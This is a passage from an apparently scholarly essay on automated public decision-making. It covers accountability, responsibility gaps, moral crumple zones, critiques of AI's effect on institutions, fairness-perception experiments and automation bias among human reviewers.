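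Judges are trained and appointed, and no employer may tell them how to rule. Editors have the least formal support, because in most democracies nobody needs a licence to run a newspaper, press codes often bind only the papers that sign up to them, and an owner can dismiss an editor who refuses an instruction.

### Are professions just a way of sharing expertise?

Richard and Daniel Susskind would not protect much of this. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), they treat professions as a response to the fact that none of us knows enough to solve all our own problems. Under a "grand bargain", society gave the professions status and monopolies so that people could get expert help. The Susskinds think the professions are failing to provide it. Most people cannot afford a first-rate lawyer, and those who can afford one can rarely tell whether the advice was good. If software can spread the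 same expertise widely at low cost, the Susskinds see little reason to hold it back.

Some advocates of wider access to professional services answer those who value a professional's character by saying that "our primary need is only for a reliable outcome". Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, identifies this claim as the heart of the disagreement. These advocates concede that professional work might lose some of its moral character, but they consider wider access worth that loss.

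The history of the professions supports the Susskinds' argument. They draw on the sociologist Terence Johnson, who argued that professionalism protects an occupation's power by mystifying its work, so that clients cannot judge what they are buying. Crootof and colleagues see something similar in current debates about automation. The American Medical Association promotes "augmented" rather than artificial intelligence, lawyers stress the need for human lawyers, and fighter pilots insist that drones cannot replace them. Any of these groups may be right about safety, but they all have jobs to protect, and it is more respectable to say publicly that they catch the machine's mistakes than that they want to keep their salaries.

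Frank Pasquale, a law professor, defends the professions in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). Crootof and colleagues quote his principle that AI "should complement professionals, not replace them". He argues that professionals correct errors, that meaningful work matters for people's self-worth and communities' self-government, and that professional wages support the wider economy. The arguments about work and wages are based on the interests of the person with the job. Crootof and colleagues object that keeping doctors employed does not benefit patients if the doctors injure more of them than the machine would.

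Pasquale gave a better reason earlier, in Robohub's *Automation should complement professional expertise, not replace it* (2016). He wrote that doctors should be able to inspect the data used in medical software, restrict the settings in which it is used, and demand outputs that avoid unequal effects on different groups. On this view, a doctor answers for her choice of tool as well as for her patient, which a patient using an app alone cannot do.

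His article also shows the danger of resting the case on machines' mistakes. It cites American regulators' 2015 action against companies that claimed, without enough evidence, that their apps could help detect skin cancer from photographs of moles. Two years later, Delacroix could already cite a research system that classified such photographs about as well as 21 certified dermatologists.

Delacroix's own defence would still hold if machines improved. She argues that the client's vulnerability distinguishes a profession. Expertise does not, because all expertise solves the problem of limited knowledge, and hairdressers, carpenters and mountain guides have it too. A climber may depend on a guide for her life, but someone who is accused of murder, or who has suddenly become poor, may also lose the sense of having any say in who they are. A lawyer who treats such a client as a file, or as a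 child, makes this worse. For Delacroix, this threatens moral equality, the equal worth of people regardless of their status.

She does not object to automating parking fines, and she likes the idea of an app that tells dismissed workers about their severance pay, provided it also directs them to human help. She wants legal software to widen a lawyer's attention, for instance to a client's vulnerable relative whom the lawyer might otherwise overlook. She thinks this would remove the Susskinds' trade-off between access and moral character.

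It would do so only if someone built such systems and lawyers used them that way, which for now is a proposal. Delacroix also acknowledges that there is little evidence of growing ethical awareness in the professions. A person who cannot afford a lawyer gets neither the expertise nor the respect, so for that person the Susskinds have the stronger case.

The Susskinds' argument, however, works well for advice but much less well for binding decisions, because they are mostly discussing services that people choose to use. Someone who distrusts a tax app can stop using it, but the father cannot take his claim to another benefits office. Even a very reliable office will sometimes wrong someone, and a system that is right 99 times in 100 still gives that person no one to question.

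### What the person in the loop is there to do

Lawmakers who put a person into an automated process seldom say what they want from her. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, and one person may fill several at once:

- *Corrective*: she catches factual errors, adjusts for unusual circumstances or counters bias. An officer who finds out about the closed factory adjusts for circumstances.
- *Resilience*: she takes over, or stops everything, when the system breaks down.
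- *Justificatory*: she gives the people affected reasons for the decision.
- *Dignitary*: she makes sure that they don't feel processed like objects. Some think a human presence is enough for this, others that she must actually listen.
- *Accountability*: she is someone on whom liability or censure can fall.
- *Stand-in*: she shows that the authority has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it helps.
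- *Friction*: she slows things down, as a rule requiring human approval for each trade would slow high-speed trading.
- *"Warm body"*: she keeps her job.
- *Interface*: she helps people use the system, by typing in their answers or translating its jargon.

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop are mainly stand-ins. They also observe that different roles have different requirements: a person who corrects errors needs the power to change the result, while a person who justifies a decision needs insight into how the system reached it, but no power to alter it. A person who is there to absorb liability may only need to be present.

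Success in one role therefore tells us little about success in another. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS, which accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, the error rate was much lower but still very bad, at 44 per cent. Neither figure measures whether a reviewer could have defended an accusation to the worker who received it.

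Suppose the benefits officer reads the father's file, telephones him, misunderstands what he says about the factory and stops the payment. She has failed to correct the error, but she can still explain what she asked, what she thought he meant and why that seemed decisive, and a tribunal can tell her that she should have asked for the employer's letter. Now suppose a contractor in another city checks the software's output and fixes most of its mistakes. He corrects far more errors than she does, but no family knows he exists and he owes none of them an explanation.

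If a study finds that reviewers miss most errors, that is strong evidence against relying on them as a safeguard, but it does not by itself show that they cannot answer for their decisions. However, a reviewer who *could not* have noticed anything wrong cannot answer for her decision, because she has no judgement of her own to explain.

A person can also justify a decision without answering for it. A clerk who fully understands the software but cannot change its decision can explain that decision to the father, as a press officer explains a minister's policy. If he asks why *she* thought it was reasonable, she can truthfully say that she didn't, and that she had no other option on the computer.

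### When nobody can fairly answer

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the *responsibility gap* in 2004. He starts from the common view that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they understood well enough and could control. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets that condition. The manufacturer knows how a washing machine will behave, and an owner who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then does harm, neither of them meets the condition, and there may be nobody else who does.

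The housing benefit software would not create this gap if it only applied written rules. Colorado's system did not create it either, because programmers had written every incorrect rule. A fraud model that learned from data to treat irregular wages as suspicious would come closer to creating it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps. In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for the harm. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain their part in it to one another. In a *public accountability gap*, officials cannot explain a decision to a public forum, which is the failure closest to Bovens's concern. An *active responsibility gap* arises before the harm, when the people who build and use a system do not recognise or cannot carry out their duty to prevent it.

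Many people argue that using a learning machine doesn't free anyone from blame. Whoever chose to use an unpredictable system knew that it was unpredictable, much as the owner of a large dog knows that it might bite. The designers could have tested it for longer, and the office could have chosen not to use it for decisions about people's rent. This argument seems right about culpability in most cases, so "nobody could have known" is a poor excuse.

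It deals less well with the public accountability gap. The director of the benefits office can answer for the policy by explaining why she bought the fraud model, what tests it passed and how many errors she thought acceptable. But she cannot say why it was reasonable to stop this father's benefit, because neither she nor anyone else considered that question. Whether her answer about the policy should be enough is a separate dispute about institutions.

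Even when individuals are responsible for a decision, a forum still has to identify them. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Decisions pass through many people, staff move on, and an organisation's conduct can come from what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of the whole, or each person for their own contribution. Bovens considers the last option the fairest and notes that it is characteristic of the professions, but it also takes the most work. Punishing any member for the whole organisation's conduct is quick but rarely defensible, since it treats a statistician who merely processed the figures the same as the director who ordered the fraud.

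Some of the difficulty comes from human choices rather than the technology. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) cites Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 list of barriers to accountability for software: many people share the work, bugs are accepted, people blame the computer, and companies own programs without being liable for them. All four can arise with software that doesn't learn. A legislature could remove the last barrier by making companies liable.

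### When the wrong person answers

A gap in accountability creates pressure to find someone to hold responsible. Haselager warned that this might lead to scapegoating, because our usual ways of assigning responsibility do not work on machines, while the people nearest to them are available to blame. Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. In an automated system, however, the human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

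One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure but jammed open, letting cooling water drain out. Backup pipes could not help because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

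The operators, surrounded by alarms, believed there was too much water in the system and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission's report also said that the accident would have been a minor incident if not for human failures.

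Elish argues that the operators' mistake made sense given what they could see. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners to save time and money. The operators controlled only a few minutes of an accident whose conditions the designers and managers had set.

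Elish also describes a case in which the operator did not take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses because a software fault could hide from the technician that it had already delivered a dose. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this happened because the technician could not see the malfunction, and because the public heard about it only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already assigned the fault. On this account, an operator is most likely to become a crumple zone after a sudden, public disaster in which they were visibly at the controls.

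A few well-known accidents cannot show how common the pattern is, and Elish says she is studying public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. But Crootof and colleagues report that American judges also regularly assign liability for accidents involving robots to the human in the loop instead of the people who designed or deployed the robot.

Requiring signatures on automated decisions can have the same effect less visibly. An authority worried about a responsibility gap might require an officer to approve every case. Every letter would then carry a name, and when the father's story reached the newspapers, the office could say that a trained member of staff had reviewed his file. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible if she had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The officer with two hundred files may lack the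 time, just as the Three Mile Island operators lacked the information.

A professional's right to refuse makes this harder to judge. A doctor who signs what she has not read could have refused, unlike the officer, so it is fairer to hold her to account for signing. But a hospital that allows her two minutes for each scan can also point to her licence and her right to refuse when something goes wrong. This makes her easier to blame than the officer, although she had even less time to look.

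## Why legitimate power might need a person who answers

Making a doctor or a benefits officer answer for a system's decisions can be unfair to them, so we need a good reason to do it. The first two premises are meant to give that reason. They say that legitimate power needs someone who answers for its use, and that where a decision takes judgement, this must be the person who judged. An authority could reject both premises and instead offer the father compensation, published error rates or fewer mistakes. Four arguments favour having a person answer, but they do not all support the same premise.

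### Reasons, and someone to defend them

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the powerful have a duty to explain how they decide, including what their software does. He claims that power must serve good ends, follow proper procedures and be held by the right people. Competent members of the community must also be able to find out whether it does, and they can't without such explanations. An office that relies on a system it cannot explain therefore fails this last requirement, even when the system decides well.

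For example, the father and his neighbours need to be able to confirm that the office stopped his benefit because of his income, under a rule that parliament passed. If the office can't explain its fraud model, they can't rule out that the model has learned to treat his surname as a sign of fraud.

One objection is that officials can't reliably explain themselves either. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, praised its quality, and denied that its position had influenced them. An officer might likewise stop the benefit because she disliked the father's tone, then sincerely write that she stopped it because his income was too high.

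Lazar's defenders can reply that public reasons commit the office as well as report the officer's thinking. If the officer writes that a quarter's income above the limit is decisive whatever its source, a tribunal can test that as a reading of the law without knowing what she was thinking, and the father's neighbour can hold the office to it next month. This answers the objection, but it weakens the link to the second premise, because someone who never judged the case, such as the office's lawyer, could write the same justification, perhaps better than the officer.

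American courts limit that move. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they have generally upheld an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on, not on better ones its lawyers thought of later. A reason nobody acted on seems a poor answer to someone who asks why he lost his benefit. But the grounds are the agency's, so even this rule does not require any one person to have held them. Lazar's argument strongly supports the first premise, but the second needs support from elsewhere.

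### People who could be judged themselves

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgement on the basis of democratic equality. They expect the usual defence, that people catch errors machines miss, to weaken as the technology improves. They argue that citizens of a democracy rule one another, and that judging someone is a way of ruling them. For this to be self-rule, whoever judges must be someone who could have been in the other person's place, exposed to the same process and the same effects. Software cannot go to prison or lose its home, so it cannot judge us as an equal, however accurate it is.

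Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members come from the same public as the defendant. They add, half-jokingly, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants.

In much of government, though, the person deciding could not swap places with the person affected. An official who decides a foreigner's asylum claim is a citizen and will never need to make one in that country. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely to apply for housing benefit. If their decisions are legitimate anyway, role reversal is not necessary for legitimacy. We could loosen the requirement so that a judge need only live under the same laws and be capable of falling ill or becoming poor. But then the minister who approved the benefits software meets it too, since she might need the benefit one day. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the minister never faced this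 father, so she never had to think "that could be me" about him. That seems important when the question is whether to imprison someone, and less so when it is whether a quarter's income was above a limit.

The jury also makes it harder to use their argument to support the second premise. Jurors usually deliberate in secret, give no reasons and face no consequences for a verdict that others dislike. They are about as far from Bovens's definition of accountability as a decision-maker can be. Role reversal gives us a reason to want a person to *judge*, but that person need not answer to anyone.

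### Decisions nobody can follow

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is about understanding and taking part. He models his argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's worry about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Even if experts do know best, Estlund thinks, it doesn't follow that they may rule the rest of us, who could reasonably refuse to accept their claim to do so. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms:

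1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people it binds can, to some degree, understand it and take part in it.
2. Systems that find patterns in very large sets of data are often too opaque for people to do either.
3. So the more public decisions depend on such systems, the less legitimate they become.

He considers two remedies. We could resist such systems, which would mean giving up real benefits, or accommodate them by adding human review or helping people follow what the systems do. He doubts that either remedy will work without sacrificing other things we value about public decisions.

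The first step is demanding, since most people have never understood the procedures that bind them. Few claimants could explain the American food stamp rule that Citron described, and fewer still could say how a central bank sets interest rates. Danaher's defenders can reply that *somebody* understands such procedures. The father can take the letter to an advice centre, where a volunteer who knows the regulations can tell him which question to ask. If the model is opaque enough, neither the volunteer nor the officer can help him, and possibly the company that built it can't either.

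That is a good reply, but it makes opacity the problem rather than automation. The housing benefit software applies written rules that anyone with the code could check, so it may be easier to follow than a panel of officials who meet behind closed doors. If we mainly care about understanding, we should sometimes prefer the software. The argument also doesn't show that one person must judge the case. An office could satisfy Danaher with a readable program and a good way for claimants to add facts.

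### Someone who can refuse

Rules are sometimes unjust, and sensible rules sometimes produce injustice in cases nobody foresaw. The people who apply a rule are a last safeguard because they can decline to apply it, whereas software applies it every time. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth forty shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries regularly valued the stolen goods at thirty-nine to spare the thieves, which a program using market prices would not have done.

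*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) uses a more famous example. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disobeyed orders by not passing on a warning of incoming American missiles, and the warning turned out to be a system error. His case is not ideal for this argument because he was correcting a machine, rejecting a report he thought was false rather than a rule he thought was unjust. The jurors, by contrast, knew what the law required and refused to go along with it.

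Bad people can also refuse. In the American South, all-white juries acquitted white men who had killed Black people, using the same freedom as the jurors who spared thieves. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage. An automated licence office would have treated the couples she turned away better than she did.

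Unlike the Southern juries, though, Davis had to answer for her refusal. The couples sued her, a federal judge jailed her for several days, and her deputies issued the licences. The power to refuse is much less dangerous when the person who uses it must defend the refusal to someone who can overrule them. This is the best support so far for the second premise, because only the person who decided can say why they departed from the rule.

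Another version of the argument concerns how many people a government needs to cooperate. A government that wants to evict thousands of families unjustly needs hundreds of officials, and some may leak the plan, stall or resign. With software, it might need only a dozen engineers. Officials have carried out many cruel orders, which suggests that we shouldn't expect too much from this safeguard. Developers can also build software that refuses some requests, as chatbots already do, but they set the refusal policy and can change it, so the government would need to persuade or replace only one company.

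### The claim that AI destroys institutions

Hartzog and Silbey, both law professors at Boston University, combine several of these worries into the much stronger thesis that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". The institutions they mean are the rule of law, universities, the free press and democratic life. They posted their paper in December 2025, and the *UC Law Journal* published it in May 2026.

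Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean a set of shared norms and values that guide a field such as medicine or journalism. Hospitals and newspapers are organisations, which put those norms into practice and draw legitimacy from them. A newspaper that stops correcting its errors loses legitimacy even if its building, staff and printing presses stay the same. Institutions last because people pass on know-how, take up roles in a hierarchy that shows who is responsible for what, and argue about when the rules should change. They think AI damages all of this in three ways.

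They argue that AI undermines expertise whether or not it works. If it seems good enough to replace people, financial pressure will lead organisations to replace them. The remaining staff will lose skills they no longer practise, and nobody will learn the job from a predecessor. If it makes mistakes, staff must spend their time catching them, or the public suffers. They cite reports that Elsa, a tool the US Food and Drug Administration uses in its approval process, invents studies.

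Where AI works, losing a skill is harmless if we no longer need it. Hartzog and Silbey think we will still need the skills AI replaces, because a system that learns from the past can fail when conditions change, and by then there may be nobody left who notices. Their evidence that skills fade is thin. They describe the research as young and rely chiefly on a survey in which office workers reported on their own thinking. They also hold that AI rarely produces truly original ideas. An argument about legitimacy should not depend on that claim, because AI could become more original and the question of who answers for its decisions would remain.

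AI also **short-circuits decisions**. When an insurer uses a filter to decide which medical bills to pay, the patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. Somebody chose the filter's rule, but she can't see it or dispute it. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax authority that demands $100,000 and says it doesn't know exactly how its system reached the figure, but that the system is free of bias and arithmetical errors. They also imagine a judge who passes an unusually long sentence because her software calculated that it was optimal.

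They have three complaints about these cases. Nobody can explain the decision to the person it affects. Nobody can tell whether a similar person would get the same result. And the judge's decision depends on matters such as whether an offender "takes responsibility", which they think require a human account of what happened and cannot be reduced to probabilities. Systems that gave reasons and applied them consistently would resolve the first two complaints but not the third, which is close to the idea behind the second premise.

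In a footnote, they credit the law professor Ari Waldman with a helpful qualification, that AI may move human judgement to an earlier stage, from people who know healthcare to people who know coding, rather than replace it. Bovens and Zouridis described the same shift in Dutch student grants.

Finally, AI **isolates people**. Colleagues who ask a chatbot instead of one another have fewer disagreements to work through and less reason to trust one another. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Among recipients, 54 per cent considered the sender less creative and 42 per cent less trustworthy. Isolation may be bad for an office, but it has the least to do with legitimate power. An officer who never talks to her colleagues can still explain her decision to a tribunal, though she may have learned less about what makes a decision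 good.

### Does the damage come from the design?

*Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces an interview with Hartzog and Silbey, who claim that the design of AI systems, rather than their misuse, makes them incompatible with civic institutions. Hartzog and Silbey use the term *affordance* for a feature of an object that suggests how to use it, as a mug suggests lifting it to our mouths. They say AI encourages us to defer to it and hand tasks over, and they expect it to do substantial harm to institutions "even in its most optimal deployments".

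Hartzog and Silbey's own reasoning doesn't quite establish this. They discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, under which a public body would keep clear human lines of accountability, make sure that staff can verify what a system does, and use AI only where it does not harm the body's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that organisations under pressure to save money and finish quickly will weaken these safeguards, but they don't show that a body that kept them would decay. Their reply may well be true, but then the damage comes from the design and the incentives together, and a law that changed the incentives might prevent some of it.

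Their conclusion is also more cautious than their opening. In the conclusion, they say that AI destroys institutions, or leaves them fatally weak, when organisations embrace it fully and deploy it "indiscreetly", presumably meaning indiscriminately. They also want outright bans on certain practices, such as facial recognition surveillance, and banning only some practices would make little sense if every use were equally deadly. They can defend a less dramatic claim, that AI tends to weaken institutions under the pressures most organisations face. This is still a serious charge, and it is more useful to a legislature.

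In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus warmly praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but wishes that its title said "Generative AI", because he thinks its argument applies to current approaches rather than to every possible kind of AI. That title would leave out the predictive systems that Hartzog and Silbey deliberately include. Much of their discussion of the rule of law is about tools for bail, sentencing and benefits, most of which generate no text.

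Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. His main question, according to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, is "relative to what?" He thinks they compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be, in which courts hold power to account and universities inquire freely. They admit that real institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but they don't say how much of the damage AI might repair. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help.

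Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal where law professors recommend recent work. He notes that Perlman disclosed using Claude, a chatbot, to help draft the response, and leaves readers to decide what to make of that. He finds the question about baselines fair but somewhat beside the point, because he thinks institutions were already losing their authority. In 2020, for example, when reporters at the *New York Times* objected to decisions by its opinion editor, the publisher gave way instead of telling them the opinion pages were not their business. Horwitz therefore compares AI to an accelerant on a house already on fire.

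He also suggests that the two sides disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Perlman weighs costs against benefits for each use, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution, because they see the loss as catastrophic and irreversible. Precaution is reasonable if an institution that loses its experts cannot get them back. Hartzog and Silbey assert this more than they show it, though an office that has had no caseworkers for twenty years would probably struggle to train new ones.

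Perlman's question also bears on the first two premises. Automation loses a great deal compared with an officer who telephones the father, but much less compared with one who has two hundred files to clear by Friday.

### A right to a good machine decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, accepts the comparison with real officials and concludes that we may be asking for the wrong right. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he finds no general justification for letting people insist on a human decision-maker. He considers the concerns that machines are less accurate than humans across a population, that people need a human in order to take part and receive reasons, that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too little fitted to the individual, and that they harm third parties. He thinks each problem is either no worse with machines or has a better remedy.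 He argues that the limits on machine decisions should come from what predictive tools can technically do. Within those limits, he would usually give people an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

In statistics, a score is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, of the people given a 20 per cent chance of missing a court date, about 20 per cent miss it. Huq's right is broader, because he also means it to address problems of due process, privacy and discrimination.

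Such a right could do more for families like the father's than an officer would. An appeal to an officer or a tribunal usually helps only the person who brings it. But if the software wrongly stopped the benefit of one in five workers who receive several months' wages at once, a court that could examine the system might order the office to fix it for all of them, including those who never thought of appealing.

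But calibration describes groups, so it is no answer to the individuals whose cases the system gets wrong. Measuring it also requires an outcome to check the prediction against. We can see whether a defendant turns up in court, but no later event will show whether it was "unreasonable" to stop the father's benefit. Huq's proposal therefore conflicts with the second premise less than it seems to, because he limits machine decisions to what prediction can handle, and the premise covers only decisions that take judgement. They do conflict in mixed cases such as bail, where a prediction about the defendant informs a judgement about how much risk justifies jailing someone.

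The inconsistency of human decision-makers supports Huq's view. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one immigration judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. Somebody answered for each decision, since the judges had to give reasons and applicants could appeal. The outcome still depended heavily on which judge the applicant got.

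This damages the view that a person who answers is *enough* for legitimacy, but the first premise is only that such a person is necessary. It also shows that case-by-case accountability tends to miss patterns. An appeal court that reads one file sees a judge's plausible reasons but not the pattern across a thousand files. Software would at least treat two identical applicants alike. But it would also repeat a mistake in every case, as Colorado's did, whereas a harsh judge affects only the people who come before her.

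The remaining challenge is to the idea that a person must answer at all. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. That test does not depend on whether the authority is a person. If software is better than officials at getting money to the families who should have it, the test favours the software, and more strongly as the software improves, whereas such improvements do not strengthen any of the four arguments for a person.

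Insisting on a person therefore becomes more harmful. Imagine that officers wrongly stop 4 benefits in every 100 and software wrongly stops 1. Among 10,000 families, 300 more would wrongly lose their rent money if the office kept its officers so that a person judged every case. Many of those 300 would surely give up the officer. An office could compromise by having a person judge the case afresh whenever a family objects, but the payment may already have stopped by then.

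Results alone can't establish legitimacy, however, because somebody has to choose which results count and measure them. If the public cannot question those people, it has only their word that the system performs well. So even if we judge authorities by outcomes, someone must answer for the system, and the first premise survives in a modified form. The second premise is easier to challenge. The case for having a person make the judgment gets weaker where we can measure errors and they keep falling. But if nobody can say what the right answer would have been, as with "unreasonable", no results can show that the software does better. Raz himself allowed that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well.

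### What people find fair

Perceived legitimacy is easier to study, and researchers have run several experiments on whether people mind being judged by a machine. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reports one of the most useful. The study recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about three decisions: whether police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant saw one of four arrangements, the same one in all three stories. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out.

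| Who decides | All three | Policing | School places | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| An official with an algorithm, who always does their own analysis | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| An official with an algorithm, who usually relies on it alone | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

In every story, participants rated decisions with high human involvement as the fairest and fully automated ones as the least fair, but the gaps were modest, and even the lowest rating was above the middle of the scale. In the policing story, participants thought a police officer acting alone was no fairer than a machine acting alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this may reflect distrust of the police after cases such as the murder of George Floyd.

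Participants also rated how accurate each arrangement seemed. They expected an official and an algorithm working fully together to be the most accurate, which explained a large part of that arrangement's advantage over an official alone. Expected accuracy did not explain why they disliked full automation, since they thought an algorithm alone was about as accurate as an official alone. The experiment did not show what else bothered them, but the result is consistent with people valuing a person's involvement for its own sake.

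Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested possible explanations in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Their stories about a consumer refund, bail and a prison sentence varied whether a human or an AI judge decided, whether the parties got a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. Participants saw the human judge as fairer, but a hearing and an understandable decision from the AI judge narrowed the gap, and in some conditions the AI judge seemed no less fair than a human one. The human judge's advantage had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether a party could speak or be understood. This finding is in tension with the Max Planck result about accuracy and with arguments that value the human encounter.

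*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at what a human adds. The researchers first interviewed 21 holiday-rental owners and showed them a system based on one that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal rentals. One liked the idea of a civil servant because it gives the owner a chance to "at least defend and argue". The researchers then showed versions of the system to 223 people online, varying whether the AI sent warning letters by itself or a civil servant evaluated its output and decided. They also varied the type of model and where its data came from.

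Participants rated the version with a civil servant as more able, more benevolent and more honest. They also rated it as fairer, which seemed to be because they saw it as more able and honest, not because they saw it as more benevolent. On a scale from −3 to 3, benevolence averaged −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with the civil servant, so people found the authority unkind either way. Earlier studies had found no clear benefit from adding a human, and Yurrita and colleagues think this may be because the human in those studies only supervised the system. If they are right, people notice whether a human supervises or decides. But the study had no version in which a human decided without AI, so we can't tell from it whether the AI's presence lowered the ratings.

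Other results go the opposite way. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a survey in which students thought an algorithm would make fairer university admissions decisions than a committee. In another study, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black members. Both groups may have been asking Perlman's question and comparing the machine with the officials they actually expected to meet.

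Governments have practical reasons to care whether people think procedures are fair, since research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others links that belief to willingness to obey the law. But the belief doesn't establish whether the benefits office has the right to stop the father's payment. Majority approval of automated decisions doesn't give him a reason for his, and people who dislike such decisions might just be unused to them. People's ratings also depend on beliefs that may be false. Participants in the Max Planck study expected machines and officials to be about equally accurate, although decades of research suggest that statistical models usually predict better than people.

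That study also gives a direct reason not to treat the ratings as a test of the argument. Participants gave almost the same score to an official who decided alone and to one who usually followed the algorithm without analysing the case, and the difference was not statistically significant. Under the fourth premise, most of the second official's approvals would be nominal. Participants may not care about that, or they may have assumed that the official would look at the case whenever it mattered.

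## Whether approving a machine's advice is a real check: evidence from public agencies

An official can look closely at a case "whenever it matters" only if she can tell when it matters. Experiments and failed public systems can show how often approvers judge cases themselves, and whether the people affected are better off when they do. No experiment could refute the fourth premise, that an approver can answer only for a case she judged herself, because it is a claim about what ought to count as answering for a case.

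### Why attention fades

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice that one's own check would have shown to be wrong. An officer commits an error of commission if she stops the father's benefit because the software proposed it, even though his letter about the factory is in the file. She commits an error of omission if she never opens a file that would have worried her because the software raised no alert about the family.

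Much of the research began with cockpits and control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She also found it odd that an organisation automates a decision because people are not good enough at it, and then asks people to say when the machine is wrong.

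John Zerilli and his co-authors call this difficulty the *control problem* and divide it into four parts. People lack the capacity to follow a fast or complicated system. Their attention drifts. Their attitude changes as they come to trust a system that is nearly always right. Their skills also fade, so an officer who has approved proposals for five years may have forgotten how to trace a missing employer.

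This change in attitude explains why more accurate software can make the officer a worse reviewer. If the benefits software were wrong in one file out of three, she would find mistakes every morning and stay suspicious. If it is wrong in one file out of two hundred, she has to read a week's files to find a single mistake, and ten minutes of reading nearly always confirms what she already assumed. Skimming is then a fairly sensible use of her time, except when a file does contain a mistake, as the father's does. Zerilli and his co-authors report that the problem affects experts as much as novices and that training does little to fix it. There is also some evidence that it gets worse when other tasks compete for attention, as they do in most benefits offices.

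They think the danger practically disappears once a system is reliable enough, because a reviewer who misses errors does little harm when there are very few. The hardest systems to supervise are good enough to win people's trust but still wrong often enough to hurt someone. For high-stakes decisions, they would generally avoid tools that are not significantly better than a person. That is sound advice about errors, but it does not help a family that wants someone to answer for a decision, because reviewers are most likely to approve in name only when the system is nearly perfect.

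Airports partly address inattentive checking with X-ray machines that occasionally insert a fake gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener spots it. A benefits office could similarly slip a few proposals it knows to be wrong into the queue, and withdraw them before any letter goes out. This would give officers a reason to keep looking and give a regulator some evidence of whether they read the files.

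### What oversight rules expect of people

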